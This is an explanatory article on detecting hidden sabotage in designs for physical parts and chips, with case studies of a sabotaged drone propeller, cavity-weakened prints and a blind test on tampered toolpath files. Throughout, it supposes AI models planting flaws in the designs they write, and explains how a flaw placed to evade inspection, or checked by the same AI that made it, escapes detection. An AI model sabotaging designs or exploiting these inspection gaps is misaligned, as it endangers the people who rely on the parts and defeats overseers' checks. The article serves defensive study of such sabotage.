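# Detecting hidden sabotage in AI-generated designs for physical objects

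## How a design becomes an object, and what inspection checks

Sabotage, in engineering, is a flaw that someone deliberately puts into a design or production process, hoping nobody will notice. An honest mistake can produce an identical flaw. Manufacturers have long worried about sabotage by people, such as an angry employee or an intruder in the company network. AI models now do some design work too, writing the programs that define mechanical parts in computer-aided design (CAD), the instructions that drive printers and milling machines, and the code that describes circuits. A model might plant a flaw because somebody trained or instructed it to, or because its training went wrong.

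Much of the public evidence about catching such flaws comes from cases that didn't involve an AI designer, including a drone propeller that researchers weakened by altering its design file and malware that falsified engineering simulations. Every check between the design and the finished object compares the object, or a file used along the way, with some reference. A flaw gets through when the reference contains the same flaw or has no bearing on it.

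### A bracket

A bracket that holds a pump to a wall, for example, begins as a specification, which states what the object must do. The bracket must carry 20 kg, fit four bolts at a given spacing, and weigh less than 300 g. The specification already leaves out much of what the customer knows. If the pump vibrates and nobody wrote that down, no later test will check whether the bracket withstands vibration.

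The designer then builds a CAD model. A parametric CAD file stores exact curves and surfaces, the constraints that tie dimensions together, and a history of modelling steps, so that a change to one dimension carries through to everything that depends on it (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026, *Parametric CAD Bench v3*). It usually doesn't record the reason for each choice. For example, it records that a rib is 4 mm thick, but not that a 3 mm rib would crack. The CAD program confirms that the shape is a closed solid, and a colleague compares the dimensions with the specification. For a part that bears a load, an engineer may also run a finite element analysis, a simulation that splits the part into small pieces and computes the stress in each. The engineer chooses the loads, so the simulation covers only the situations that somebody thought of.

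For printing, software exports the model as a mesh of flat triangles, which only approximates curves. A round hole of radius r becomes a polygon with n sides, and the middle of each side sits r(1 − cos(π/n)) from the true circle. For a 10 mm hole with 32 sides, that gap is 0.024 mm, which rarely matters. The export also discards the modelling history and usually the named dimensions and tolerances, which is a more serious loss. STL, the most common mesh format, does not even store the unit of length. One can still measure how thick the rib is, but the file no longer records how thick the designer wanted it to be. Routine checks establish that the mesh has no gaps and that its triangles do not cut through each other, so a mesh with the wrong shape can still pass.

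A program called a slicer then cuts the mesh into layers and writes the toolpath, the list of movements and actions that the printer carries out, usually in a language called G-code. Slicing loses some information, but it also adds the number of walls, the lattice that fills the interior, the temperature and the direction of each strand of plastic, all of which affect strength. The file for a hand-sized part can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and hardly anyone reads them. Operators look at a picture of the layers, and the software confirms that the moves stay within the machine's range. The printer can't correct for errors made in earlier steps. Stevenson (2026) notes in *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* that a printer will build a bad CAD model as accurately as a good one.

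The inside of the finished bracket is out of sight. An inspector looks the bracket over, perhaps weighs it, and measures it with calipers or with a coordinate measuring machine, which touches the surface with a probe at chosen points. These methods mostly check the outside. Makers of aircraft parts or medical implants can also X-ray the part from many angles, or pull sample parts until they break. Scanning every part is expensive, and breaking a part gives direct evidence only about that part.

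### A chip

Suppose the object is a chip that controls how a battery charges. Its specification contains prose, tables and timing diagrams, with requirements such as cutting the current above a certain temperature. An engineer uses a language such as Verilog to turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what values the circuit stores from one clock tick to the next.

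Engineers check RTL mainly by simulation. They feed it inputs, compare the outputs with the expected values, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. They can't test every possible input. A block that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input pairs, about 1.8 × 10^19, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. A circuit with memory would need even more tests, because its output depends on sequences of inputs. Engineers therefore simulate only a sample, which can miss a hardware trojan, a hidden and malicious change to a circuit. The sample may never include the trojan's trigger (the rare condition that activates it), so its payload (the harm it then does) may never appear.

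A synthesis program converts the RTL into a netlist, the circuit as a list of connected logic gates. The conversion removes comments and most of the structure that made the code readable, and it can turn a single plus sign into a couple of hundred gates. Equivalence checking can then prove automatically that the netlist gives the same output as the RTL for every input, which is a much stronger check than simulation. A separate analysis confirms that signals arrive in time for the next clock tick.

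Another program places the gates and routes the wires between them, producing the layout, which describes the circuit as shapes to be made on the chip. A connection in the netlist becomes a set of overlapping polygons on several layers, so a checking program has to reconstruct the circuit from the shapes before it can compare it with the netlist. A separate program checks widths and spacings against the factory's rules.

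The factory, often run by another company in another country, makes the chip. Standard tests after manufacture apply prepared input patterns to detect production defects, such as a wire stuck at one value. Engineers derive those patterns from the netlist, so the tests do not target circuitry that is not in the netlist. The chip's transistors lie under layers of metal, so seeing the circuitry requires a microscope and, in most cases, destroying the chip.

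In both chains, nearly every check compares one stage with the one before it, such as the netlist with the RTL, the layout with the netlist, or the finished bracket with the CAD model. These checks can catch a flaw introduced partway through because it creates a mismatch, but they pass if the flaw was already in the first CAD model or the first RTL, since all the later stages match it. Only a comparison with the specification can expose such a flaw, and that comparison covers only selected loads and sampled inputs and depends on a reviewer's attention.

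### Where the saboteur stands

How hard sabotage is to detect therefore depends on where the saboteur works.

One way to sabotage a design is to alter a good one that somebody else made, as happened with the drone propeller. The original may still exist in a backup or on the designer's computer. It can then serve as a golden reference, which is a design, file or part known to be good that can be compared with a suspect one. The comparison can take very little effort. A checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, will in practice change if anyone alters a single character. The defender has to keep the reference out of the saboteur's reach and remember to use it.

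A saboteur can also leave the design alone and tamper with what simulates or makes the object, such as the simulation package, the slicer, the printer's control program or the chip factory. Comparing design files won't detect this, because the design is unchanged. The golden reference has to be a physical object or a recording, such as an earlier part that passed its tests, or the sound and power use of the same printer during a good run. Engineers call physical traces like sound and power use a side channel. Two runs never match exactly, even without tampering, so someone must decide how much difference is suspicious. If the saboteur also controls the software that reports the measurements, it can show good readings for a bad part.

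The remaining possibility is that the saboteur writes the original design, which leaves no clean version to compare against. The flawed file will pass a checksum if nobody has altered it since, and the netlist will pass equivalence checking if it reproduces the design accurately, flaw included.

Two honest engineers with the same specification will draw different brackets, and most of the differences will be harmless, so it is hard to detect sabotage by commissioning a second design from someone else and comparing the two. Comparison can also go wrong when the shapes are identical. Chen and colleagues note that their scoring program, which lines up the centres of a part's faces, can give a correct shape less than full marks because its author used different modelling steps.

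The defender then has to rely on the specification and on physical tests against it, which can only check what the specification covers. A charging controller can meet every written requirement and still do something that no requirement forbids. The problem is worse if the same AI system wrote the design, picked the load cases and reviewed the result, because the checks are then not independent of the design or of each other. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail at once because they share a component or assumption.

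Human designers have always been able to hide sabotage in their designs. AI mostly changes the scale, since a single model can write designs for thousands of customers.

### How well AI systems design in late 2026

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark for mechanical parts that AI companies now cite in their reports on new models. It contains 17,900 part programs in 106 families, including gears, springs and fasteners. About half of the families are tied to published industrial standards. In its best-known task, a model receives pictures of a part from four sides and writes CAD code that rebuilds it. According to BenchCAD's leaderboard page, the scoring program compares the rebuilt part with the original on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cubes. It divides the volume that both shapes fill by the volume that at least one of them fills, so a perfect match scores 1.

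When the benchmark came out, the leading general-purpose models did badly. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 0.318 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a composite measure that counts fine features and the choice of CAD operations as well as overlap. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had reported overlap scores for its model Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.437 from the pictures alone and 0.843 with tools that let it run code and look at the results. Both scores come from a random subset of 1,000 parts. Two weeks later, Stevenson (2026) reported 95.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark*.

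That leaves little room for improvement on the original test, and its makers have moved on to harder ones. Version 2.1 includes rebuilding whole assemblies from engineering drawings and wiring circuit boards. Stevenson reported on 20 November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 on this version inside Anthropic's coding tool, against 0.444 for Fable 5.1 in the same set-up. Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 on the benchmark's standard set-up. BenchCAD warns against comparing scores across set-ups or between versions 2.0 and 2.1.

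Overlap measures shape, and small errors barely change it. If the designer of a 100-cubic-centimetre bracket forgets one bolt hole, 5 mm wide through a 5 mm plate, the missing hole comes to about 0.1 cubic centimetres. The overlap is still 0.999, but nobody could mount the bracket properly. Zhang and colleagues describe such a part as one that "passes the eye but fails the caliper". A second limit matters more for sabotage, which is that scoring by overlap requires a correct design to compare against. A benchmark has this golden reference for every part, but a company that asks an AI system for a new bracket has none.

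Chen and colleagues use a stricter test. Systems must produce editable models in the program FreeCAD, and a scorer checks named dimensions as well as shape. In September the best system, Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's coding tool, averaged 61.03% over 100 tasks and 84.66% on the 40 that start from an engineering drawing. Chen and colleagues caution that these checks do not certify a part as ready for manufacture.

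Scores are much lower when the scorer tests what a part does. *CAD-bench*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has 17 tasks that range from a plain cube to gearboxes, and its scorer runs a physics simulation to check whether the gearboxes turn. Among the models of mid-2026, the best agent (a model that can run tools and revise its work) scored 0.677 overall. On the four functional tasks, agents averaged 0.141, and models that had to answer in one go averaged 0.037. In the most extreme case, the right-angle gearbox, agents produced a valid CAD file in 96.9% of attempts but averaged 4.0% on function. Newer models have probably improved on this, but a valid file is still poor evidence that a gearbox works.

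In the same paper, the researchers calibrated the scorer by testing it on parts with known defects. One part had a rigid bar across the axle holes in place of a gear pair. It built without errors and had roughly the right outer dimensions, but it scored zero in the simulation because nothing could turn. A flange with all four bolt holes missing scored 0.341 on a generic comparison of geometry and 0.176 on the full test. A socket-head screw with no socket still scored 0.629 on the full test, although no key could drive it. A single averaged score could hide a defect that makes a part useless, even though the researchers knew what was wrong with each part and had a correct version for comparison.

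Models are also weak at editing designs, which makes up much of everyday CAD work. McCarthy and Perrett (2026), at the CAD company Autodesk's research arm, built a benchmark from professional designers' editing requests. In July they found that the leading models were improving but still far behind human designers.

In electronics, some evidence comes from physical objects. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026), published in November, describes how Claude designed a handheld virtual pet, a speakerphone and a hub for a voice assistant. The prototypes worked without anyone having to correct the circuits. A little over a year earlier, the models that Anthropic tried could not reliably lay out a circuit board. Stevenson adds that the model chose the components, routed the boards, wrote the built-in software and modelled cases for 3D printing. OpenAI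 similarly claims that GPT-6 Astra can produce a complete board from a finished circuit diagram. In *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, Posch (2026) asked whether that was only a demonstration that depends on controlled conditions. Anthropic's three devices suggest that, for simple consumer products, AI can do more than that.

A circuit board connects finished chips. Designing a chip is a larger job, and AI helps with that too. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* describes Anthropic using its own models to help design its AI chips.

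A working prototype is better evidence than an overlap score, but it is evidence only that the device does what its makers tested. A device with a hidden extra function would pass the same test.

### What a detection rate is worth

Judging how well a check performs requires three numbers. The detection rate is the share of sabotaged items that the check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are sabotaged. It does not depend on the check, and people tend to forget it.

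Suppose a company receives 10,000 designs and 10 of them contain sabotage, a base rate of 0.1%. Its check has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so it flags 9 of the 10 sabotaged designs and about 200 of the 9,990 sound ones. Only 4.3% of the flagged designs contain sabotage. With detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of flagged designs that contain sabotage is db / (db + f(1 − b)). When b is small enough, most flagged designs are false alarms.

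Honest mistakes make sabotage even harder to identify. The benchmark results suggest that such mistakes will be common in AI-written designs for some time. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 designs contain a mistake and the check finds mistakes as readily as sabotage. It then flags 900 mistaken designs, 9 sabotaged ones and about 180 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred points to sabotage. Catching the 900 mistakes is useful to the company, but an engineer who has seen hundreds of ordinary errors from an AI system will probably take sabotage for another one, fix it and move on.

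These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real base rate for AI-written designs. It is also optimistic to assume that a check finds sabotage as readily as mistakes, because a saboteur can plan around inspection. A saboteur who knows that the workshop measures outer dimensions will put the flaw somewhere else. A detection rate therefore applies to the kind of flaw that testers planted when they measured it, and it can be close to zero for a flaw chosen to evade that check.

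## A drone propeller weakened in its design file

In 2016 researchers from universities in Israel, Alabama and Singapore made a camera drone crash by altering the design file of one of its propellers. *dr0wned* (Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy et al., 2016) presents the attack as the first of its kind to be carried out in full, from the computer intrusion to the crash.

The researchers imagined a victim who owns a four-rotor drone and prints his own spare propellers in a tough plastic, using a desktop 3D printer that costs about $1,250. A propeller suits this demonstration because it carries load whenever the drone flies, and losing one usually brings the drone down. The researchers got into the computer that ran the printer, copied the propeller's design file and replaced it with a version that had an internal weakness. They wanted the altered propeller to fit the drone and fly at first, but break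 later.

A sound propeller and a sabotaged one looked alike side by side, and the researchers concluded that simple visual inspection would miss the change. They did not test this by asking inspectors to pick out the bad propeller, but the conclusion is plausible because the flaw had no outward sign.

For the ground tests, the researchers taped the drone to a table in a closed room and raised the motor speed quickly. A propeller printed from the original file ran at more than 15,000 revolutions per minute for over five minutes. A sabotaged one broke at 10,457 after about ten seconds. Thrust rises roughly with the square of a propeller's speed, so the sabotaged propeller broke at about half the load the intact one carried.

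The drone first flew for more than five minutes on four unsabotaged printed propellers. The researchers then replaced one of them with a sabotaged copy and sent the drone through a series of rapid climbs. The propeller worked normally at first, then broke during the fourth climb, 1 minute and 43 seconds into the flight. The fall destroyed a motor and the camera.

### Why the propeller flew at first

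The paper distinguishes a part too weak for its normal load from a part that wears out too soon. Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2017) called the second case "accelerated fatigue" in the version they presented at a security workshop a year later, and claimed it as a new category of sabotage.

Fatigue is damage from repeated loading, even when each load is far too small to break the part. A tiny crack starts where the stress is highest, often at a sharp corner or a cavity. It grows a little with every cycle, leaving less material to carry the load, until an ordinary load snaps the part, often with little warning. Accidental cavities also start such cracks. Baig, Jam and colleagues explain in *Non-destructive detection of critical defects in additive manufacturing* that pores in printed metal concentrate stress and speed up cracking under repeated loads, by an amount that depends on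 their size, shape and position.

For many materials, the number of cycles to failure follows roughly N = C / S^m, where S is the stress in each cycle and C and m depend on the material. The exponent m is often large, so a small rise in stress greatly shortens the part's life. Suppose the bracket that holds a 20 kg pump breaks at 60 kg when sound, and a flaw raises the stress at one spot by 20%. If the bracket fails when that spot reaches its limit, it now breaks at 50 kg and still passes a brief test at 40 kg. But if m is 8, its life under the pump's vibration falls by a factor of 1.2^8, or about 4.3, so a bracket that should have lasted ten years lasts a little over two. In tough materials, the same flaw can lower the breaking load by even less, because under a single pull the material gives slightly around the flaw and spreads the load.

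The drone tests are stronger evidence that the sabotage broke the propellers than that it did so through fatigue. A propeller that breaks ten seconds into a run-up may simply have been too weak for that speed. The one that flew fits fatigue better because it survived earlier climbs, but that was a single flight, and the researchers did not track a growing crack. They also did not run the unaltered propellers until they failed, so the tests can't show how much the change shortened a propeller's life.

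Still, the results help show what a short load test can detect. A full-speed run on the bench would have exposed the propeller that broke there, but the other one would have passed a gentle one-minute trial flight.

### Weighing and measuring

A cavity removes material, so a scale ought to detect it. Belikovetsky and colleagues note that internal defects change a part's weight and balance. Whether anyone could notice the change depends on how much these vary among parts without defects.

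Sturm, Williams and colleagues, in *Cyber-Physical Vunerabilities in Additive Manufacturing Systems*, had tried this two years earlier at Virginia Tech. They printed standard nylon test pieces, which are flat bars with a narrow middle that engineers pull apart to measure strength. Some came from an unaltered file and some from a file with a hidden cavity. The cavity reduced the load at which the pieces began to give way by 14% on average, from 1,085 to 930 newtons. Pieces with the cavity stretched by 5.8% of their length before breaking, compared with 10.4% for the others, and all of them broke at the cavity.

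The sound and flawed pieces had the same outside dimensions. The researchers could find no difference in weight either, because the printer builds parts in a bed of nylon powder and loose powder had filled the cavity. The cavity showed as a dark patch when a piece was held up to a light, but only because the piece was 3.2 mm thick. Pulling a piece until it broke exposed the flaw every time. Both sound and flawed pieces would probably have passed a test that stopped at 800 newtons, well below the average breaking force of either group.

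The group also tested whether operators would notice the cavity. The participants were advanced engineering students taking a course in 3D printing, and they did not notice it, according to Sturm's dissertation, *Cyber-Physical Security for Additive Manufacturing Systems*. Inspectors at an aircraft factory might have been more suspicious or had better equipment, but the students knew the process and its usual defects better than most people who print a spare part.

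A simple check before printing would have caught this flaw. An enclosed cavity appears in a mesh file as a separate closed surface inside the part, which software can easily find. Sturm and colleagues found that a common mesh-repair program could detect such surfaces but didn't alert the user by default, and they recommended turning that warning on. The warning would also flag parts that are hollow for good reason, so someone would still have to know what the designer intended. Slicers still don't solve this problem. *SAMS* (Roscoe, Hovany and colleagues, 2026) notes that they mostly make simple repairs, and that a tampered mesh can look trustworthy and yield a part that fails early.

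### How small a flaw inspectors can find

Makers of aircraft and spacecraft have used non-destructive inspection for decades to look for flaws without breaking the part. Inspectors spread a dye that seeps into surface cracks, send ultrasound through the metal or take X-rays. Each method has a probability of detection, which is the chance that it finds a flaw of a given size. This probability rises from near zero for tiny flaws to near one for large ones.

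Engineers usually summarize that curve with one number, the 90/95 flaw size. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* describes it as the size at which one can be 95% confident that the method finds at least 90% of flaws. According to NASA, the usual demonstration needs 29 specimens with a flaw of that size. An inspector with only a 90% chance of detecting each flaw would have a 0.9^29, or 4.7%, chance of finding all 29. Finding them all therefore shows, with just over 95% confidence, that the inspector detects at least 90% of such flaws. With 28 specimens the chance would be 5.2%, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

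NASA's standard lists the flaw sizes that most certified inspectors should be able to detect without being individually tested. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the table from the 2019 edition. For dye inspection of metal more than 1.9 mm thick, the smallest reliably detectable surface crack is 1.9 mm deep and 3.8 mm long.

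Dye can't reach a flaw that lies wholly inside the part. According to the table, X-ray pictures reliably detect a buried crack only when its height is at least 70% of the wall's thickness, or 7 mm in a 10 mm wall. Ultrasound reliably detects much smaller ones, about 2 mm across. Inspectors often find cracks below these sizes too. According to AFGROW, a reference on crack growth in aircraft, the size at which inspectors find half the cracks is typically less than half the size at which they find 90%, unless the inspection is automated.

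These figures come mainly from flat aluminium panels cracked by repeated loading, and the standard advises caution with other shapes and materials. A curved plastic propeller differs in both. Parker and colleagues traced some of the figures to a 1973 analysis of Space Shuttle test data and others to undocumented engineering judgement. According to NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes Used in Spacecraft* (2022), the 1973 analysis contained a key mathematical error, and even for metal the sizes leave less margin than engineers had believed. NASA had nevertheless used them for half a century without a failure.

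One reason for that record is that designers don't rely on inspection alone. They assume that the part contains a flaw just small enough for inspection to miss, and they must show that the part would still survive several times its planned life. This practice, called damage tolerance, also gives some protection against a planted flaw, if that flaw is no worse than the one they assumed.

Sabotage undermines the rest of the reasoning. ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware* describes the standard approach as assuming that dangerous flaws below a certain size are unlikely and that inspectors seldom miss larger ones. The first assumption is based on accidental manufacturing flaws, but a saboteur can put a flaw where it does the most harm, however rarely one would occur there by accident. The 90% figure also doesn't apply to a flaw chosen to evade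 inspection.

### Scanning the inside

Computed tomography (CT) is the most direct way to see inside a printed part. The scanner takes X-ray pictures from many angles and computes a three-dimensional image made of small cubes called voxels. The detector has a fixed number of pixels, so scanning a larger part produces larger voxels. With 2,000 pixels across the image, the voxels for a part 200 mm wide are at least 0.1 mm wide, and details much smaller than that are too blurred to see.

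*Probability of detection based evaluation of XCT resolution limit* (2026) measures how quickly defect detection worsens as scan resolution falls. The researchers scanned aluminium samples at four resolutions and treated the sharpest scan as the truth. The 90/95 size for a defect was 100 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) with 20-micrometre voxels and 235 micrometres with 35-micrometre voxels. The reliably detectable size therefore grew by a factor of 2.35 when the voxel size grew by a factor of 1.75.

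Whether a scan reveals a defect depends on the defect's shape as well as its size. In 2025 Baig and colleagues scanned the same piece of printed aluminium repeatedly, changing the resolution and machining the piece to smaller diameters. In one of the coarser scans, the largest defect they missed measured 95 micrometres and the smallest they found measured 38. The defects' shapes accounted for the difference, which a single 90/95 size can't capture. Detection also depends on the software that separates defects from the background. In *ML-based detection of critical defects in additively manufactured parts via X-ray computed tomography* (2025), Perghem and Beretta found that one common method missed critical defects when the voxels were large, and that methods using machine learning did better.

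So a sharp scan of a small part could well reveal a cavity like Sturm's, but a quick scan of a big part might miss it. Detection also depends on what the scan is compared with. If the inspector's software compares it with the altered design file, the cavity will match the file and the part will pass. Sturm and colleagues warn that a system monitoring the printer during the job will likewise treat the cavity as intended if it checks its readings against an infected file. An inspector is more likely to catch the problem by asking why a solid part has a hole in it, or by comparing the scan with an older propeller that flew well.

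Every part printed from a sabotaged design file carries the same flaw, so a workshop could check a whole batch of propellers for it by cutting up one and scanning the pieces at high resolution. A scan of one part reveals little about chance defects in the others, because those differ from part to part.

### Running a part until it fails

The same holds for destructive tests. A workshop would have caught the drone sabotage within minutes if it had run one propeller from each new file through a few hundred hard climbs on a test stand. This test also doesn't require a clean copy of the design, so it is the best check here for a design that was bad from its first draft.

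Fatigue testing is slow, though. At ten load cycles a second, a million cycles take about 28 hours, and some parts must survive many millions. Identical parts can also differ several-fold in fatigue life, so testing a handful of samples will expose a part that lasts minutes instead of months but may miss one that has lost a third of its life. Engineers can speed up the test by raising the load, but the part may then fail in a different way than it would in service. A propeller might also pass every vertical climb and then break in gusty sideways flight, which nobody had thought to test.

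Hobbyists skip all of this, which is reasonable for most plastic parts. Spacecraft makers cannot, because the fracture-control rules of NASA (2024) exclude printed parts from the low-risk category.

### What a signature on the file proves

The easiest defence against the drone attack would have been to use a digital signature to check whether the file had been changed. To sign a file, the designer's software computes a hash, a kind of checksum, and combines it with a secret key that only the designer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since it was signed and that the signer had the secret key.

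Sturm and colleagues point out that a hash check misses changes an attacker makes before anyone computes the hash or after the recipient has checked the file. In the drone case, the attacker altered the file on the owner's computer, so a check at download would have passed. Sturm and colleagues suggest computing the hash inside the CAD program when it creates the file, and checking it again when the printer's software loads the file. The check at loading would have stopped the sabotaged propeller, as long as the attacker couldn't also replace the key or disable the checking program.

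Now suppose an AI system put the weakness into the design when it first drew the propeller. The company signs the file, the signature is valid at every step, and the printer makes a flawed propeller from an authentic design. A manager who sees "verified" next to the file name may easily take that to mean the propeller is strong enough.

Signing is more useful when combined with a physical test. If one propeller passes a thorough fatigue test, a signature can tie later propellers to the same design file, so nobody can quietly swap the design after the test. Signing also helps investigators find out after an accident which file made the broken part and what else came from the same designer.

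But each signature covers only one file. Slicing a signed mesh produces a new, unsigned file, the toolpath, and a fault in the slicer or an intruder on the computer running it can alter the part. The workshop has to sign the toolpath separately, and needs some reason to trust it before doing so. Since hardly anyone reads toolpath files, the workshop would probably need software that screens them automatically.

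## A blind test on sabotaged toolpath files

A company that prints parts to order may receive only the toolpath. The customer keeps the CAD model, so the company has no original to compare the file with. A signature doesn't help if someone altered the file before the customer signed it. *Needle in a Haystack* (Beckwith, Naicker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such a company could still identify sabotaged files before printing them.

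The researchers split into two isolated teams. A red team of three prepared the files and planted flaws in a few of them. A blue team of six had to find the sabotaged files without seeing the original models. Every planted flaw left material out of the print, which weakens the part.

The red team produced many files from one shape by rotating it to a slightly different angle each time and running the slicer again. A slicer plans a new path for each angle, so every file was different although the part was the same. The first set contained 180 files for a flat test bar, 2 of them sabotaged. The second contained 4,320 files for a bracket, 60 of them sabotaged, with ten files for each of six sabotage methods.

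### Looking for the odd one out

The blue team had no golden reference, so it compared the files with one another. This works if most of the files are sound and sabotage changes a file more than a new angle does. Suppose the sound files for a bracket contain 50,000 printing moves on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A file with 45,000 moves is five standard deviations below the average and will stand out on a simple chart, even though nobody knows the correct number.

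The blue team extracted figures from each file, including the number of layers, the length of plastic used and how often the two most common commands appeared. In the first set, two files differed from the others in only one of these figures. The team opened them in a slicer's viewer, which draws the layers on screen, and saw that material was missing.

The second set was harder because a single count now also flagged unsabotaged files. The team combined two counts to pick out suspicious files, inspected those in the viewer and identified 30 as sabotaged. It found another 20 by their unusual number format. In total, it detected 50 of the 60 sabotaged files (83%), with no false alarms.

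The last 20 finds are weaker evidence than the first 30 because the team found them through a trace of the editing rather than through the missing plastic. A slicer or an AI model that wrote the flaw into the file from the start might not have left such a trace. The team also developed this analysis while studying the second set, so the result doesn't show how well the same rules would work on new files.

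The blue team also tried more automatic methods. One took eleven counts from each file and reduced them to two values using principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few while keeping most of the variation. A clustering program then grouped files with similar values and flagged the outliers. Another method, density-based clustering, flagged a file as an outlier if few others had similar counts.

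| Method | Found in first set (of 2) | Found in second set (of 60) | False alarms in second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined statistical analysis | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| Principal components and clustering | 2 | 28 | 7 |
| Density-based clustering | 1 | 35 | 7 |

### The flaw that every method missed

The ten files that the combined analysis missed all had the same kind of flaw, an even reduction in plastic throughout the file. The clustering methods also missed all ten.

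Beckwith and colleagues think this is because the methods responded to sudden changes, and an even reduction causes none. Each layer still resembles the layers around it. The choice of measurements probably mattered too, because both clustering methods used counts of commands and lines, which stay the same if the printer makes every move but lays down less plastic.

The blue team extracted the total length of plastic, and because every file was for the same bracket, an unusually low total should have been noticeable. But the analysis it settled on used command counts and number formats. The total would be less useful in a workshop with varied orders, where a low figure could just mean that the customer wanted a lighter part.

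The result surprised the researchers because earlier work had suggested that checks on the finished part would show this flaw most plainly. *FLAW3D* (Pearce, Yanamandra and colleagues, 2021) called an even loss of material "easily detectable" by weighing the part, and by eye in severe cases. Weighing might therefore reveal a flaw that every file comparison missed.

Weighing a part can miss sabotage, as it did with the powder-filled cavities that Sturm and colleagues tested. It also requires knowing what the part should weigh. The printing company would need that figure from the customer, because a slicer's estimate from the sabotaged file would match the sabotaged part.

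### Two shapes and a few bad files

All the files in the test came from two shapes, and Beckwith and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity probably helped the blue team. A real workshop might print a bracket, a gear and a lampshade on the same day. If the number of moves per file has a standard deviation of 30,000, removing 5,000 moves from the bracket file lowers its count by only a sixth of a standard deviation, and no chart of the whole day's files would reveal the change.

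Sorting the files by shape would help only partly. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (2025) points out that toolpaths for the same model also vary with the slicer, its settings and the printer. The test used one slicer throughout and the same main settings within each set. One could instead rebuild the shape from the toolpath and simulate its strength, but Beckwith and colleagues say this is difficult and takes a lot of computing.

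The other limit is that the red team sabotaged only 1.1% of the first set and 1.4% of the second. Beckwith and colleagues leave to future work the case where most or all of the files are bad. That case matters for AI-written designs because one AI system could write every file in a batch and weaken each in the same way. The weak files would then set the average, and a sound file would look suspicious.

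Later work has not settled how far the result extends. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) calls the blue team's results promising but notes that the methods still need to be tested on new kinds of sabotage. *Engineering Attack Vectors and Detecting Anomalies in Additive Manufacturing* (January 2026) still describes detection without a reference model as a central challenge, especially when the changes are slight.

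### What a flag would be worth in a workshop

The clustering method based on principal components flagged 35 files in the second set. Of these, 28 (80%) were sabotaged and 7 were sound. That percentage would be much lower if sabotaged files were rarer.

The method's detection rate was 28 out of 60, or 46.7%, and its false-alarm rate was 7 out of 4,260, or 0.16%. If a workshop received a million files and one in 10,000 was sabotaged, the method would flag about 47 of the 100 sabotaged files and about 1,643 of the 999,900 sound ones. About 3% of the flagged files would actually be sabotaged, since 47 / (47 + 1,643) ≈ 0.03.

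Computer security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small office whose computers log a million records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, much more than the detection rate, limits how useful an intrusion detector can be.

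In the toolpath test, too, cutting false alarms by 90% would raise the share of correct flags more than catching every bad file would. If the clustering method caught every bad file, the share in the workshop would rise only from 3% to 6%. If it caught the same number as before but raised a tenth as many false alarms, the share would rise to 22%. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one sound file in 21,000.

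The combined analysis raised no false alarms on 4,260 clean files, but its false-alarm rate could still be above zero. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, which here is 0.07%. At that rate, with 83% of sabotaged files detected and one sabotaged file in 10,000, only 11% of flags would be correct. The files were also variations on one bracket, so they provide less evidence than 4,260 unrelated files would.

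A detection method can still be useful when few of its flags are correct. A workshop that prints 10,000 files a year would get about 17 flags from the clustering method, and someone could check them all in an afternoon. The chance that the one bad file was among them would be slightly less than even. Still, Axelsson expected that people who mostly see false alarms would soon learn to ignore them, even when they had time to investigate each one. The false-alarm rate would probably also be higher for varied orders than it was for a single bracket.

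### Comparing a toolpath with the manual

A more recent approach, *LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026), uses three language models and an ordinary program to compare each file with the documentation for the printer and the plastic. The first model extracts settings such as temperature, layer height and plastic flow from the toolpath, and the second extracts the recommended range for each setting from the manuals. The program then calculates how far each setting falls outside its range, and the third model decides whether the file is sound or will cause one of four defects, including too little plastic.

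The researchers tested the system on 200 files, 40 sound and 160 defective, for two printers and two plastics. The best combination of models classified 87.5% of them correctly, compared with 59.5% for a single model that read the toolpath without the manuals or the calculated deviations. The combination recognized nearly all the defective files. Since the manual doesn't change when somebody alters a file, checking files against it might catch a uniform reduction in plastic that a comparison between files misses.

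The test doesn't settle that, because its defects came from unsuitable settings that nobody had tried to hide. To save cost, the system also works from a file with most of the layers removed, so it judges the settings more than the path itself.

False alarms were the main weakness. In a preliminary trial with eight unsabotaged files, the best combinations wrongly flagged four and the worst flagged all eight. The researchers had deliberately included some with unusual settings, so the rate for everyday files may be lower. But if the system flagged half of all unsabotaged files and one file in 10,000 were sabotaged, only about one flagged file in 5,000 would be sabotaged. The system could still suit a beginner who wants to avoid ruined prints because, as Eslaminia and colleagues point out, a false alarm only leads to a second look.

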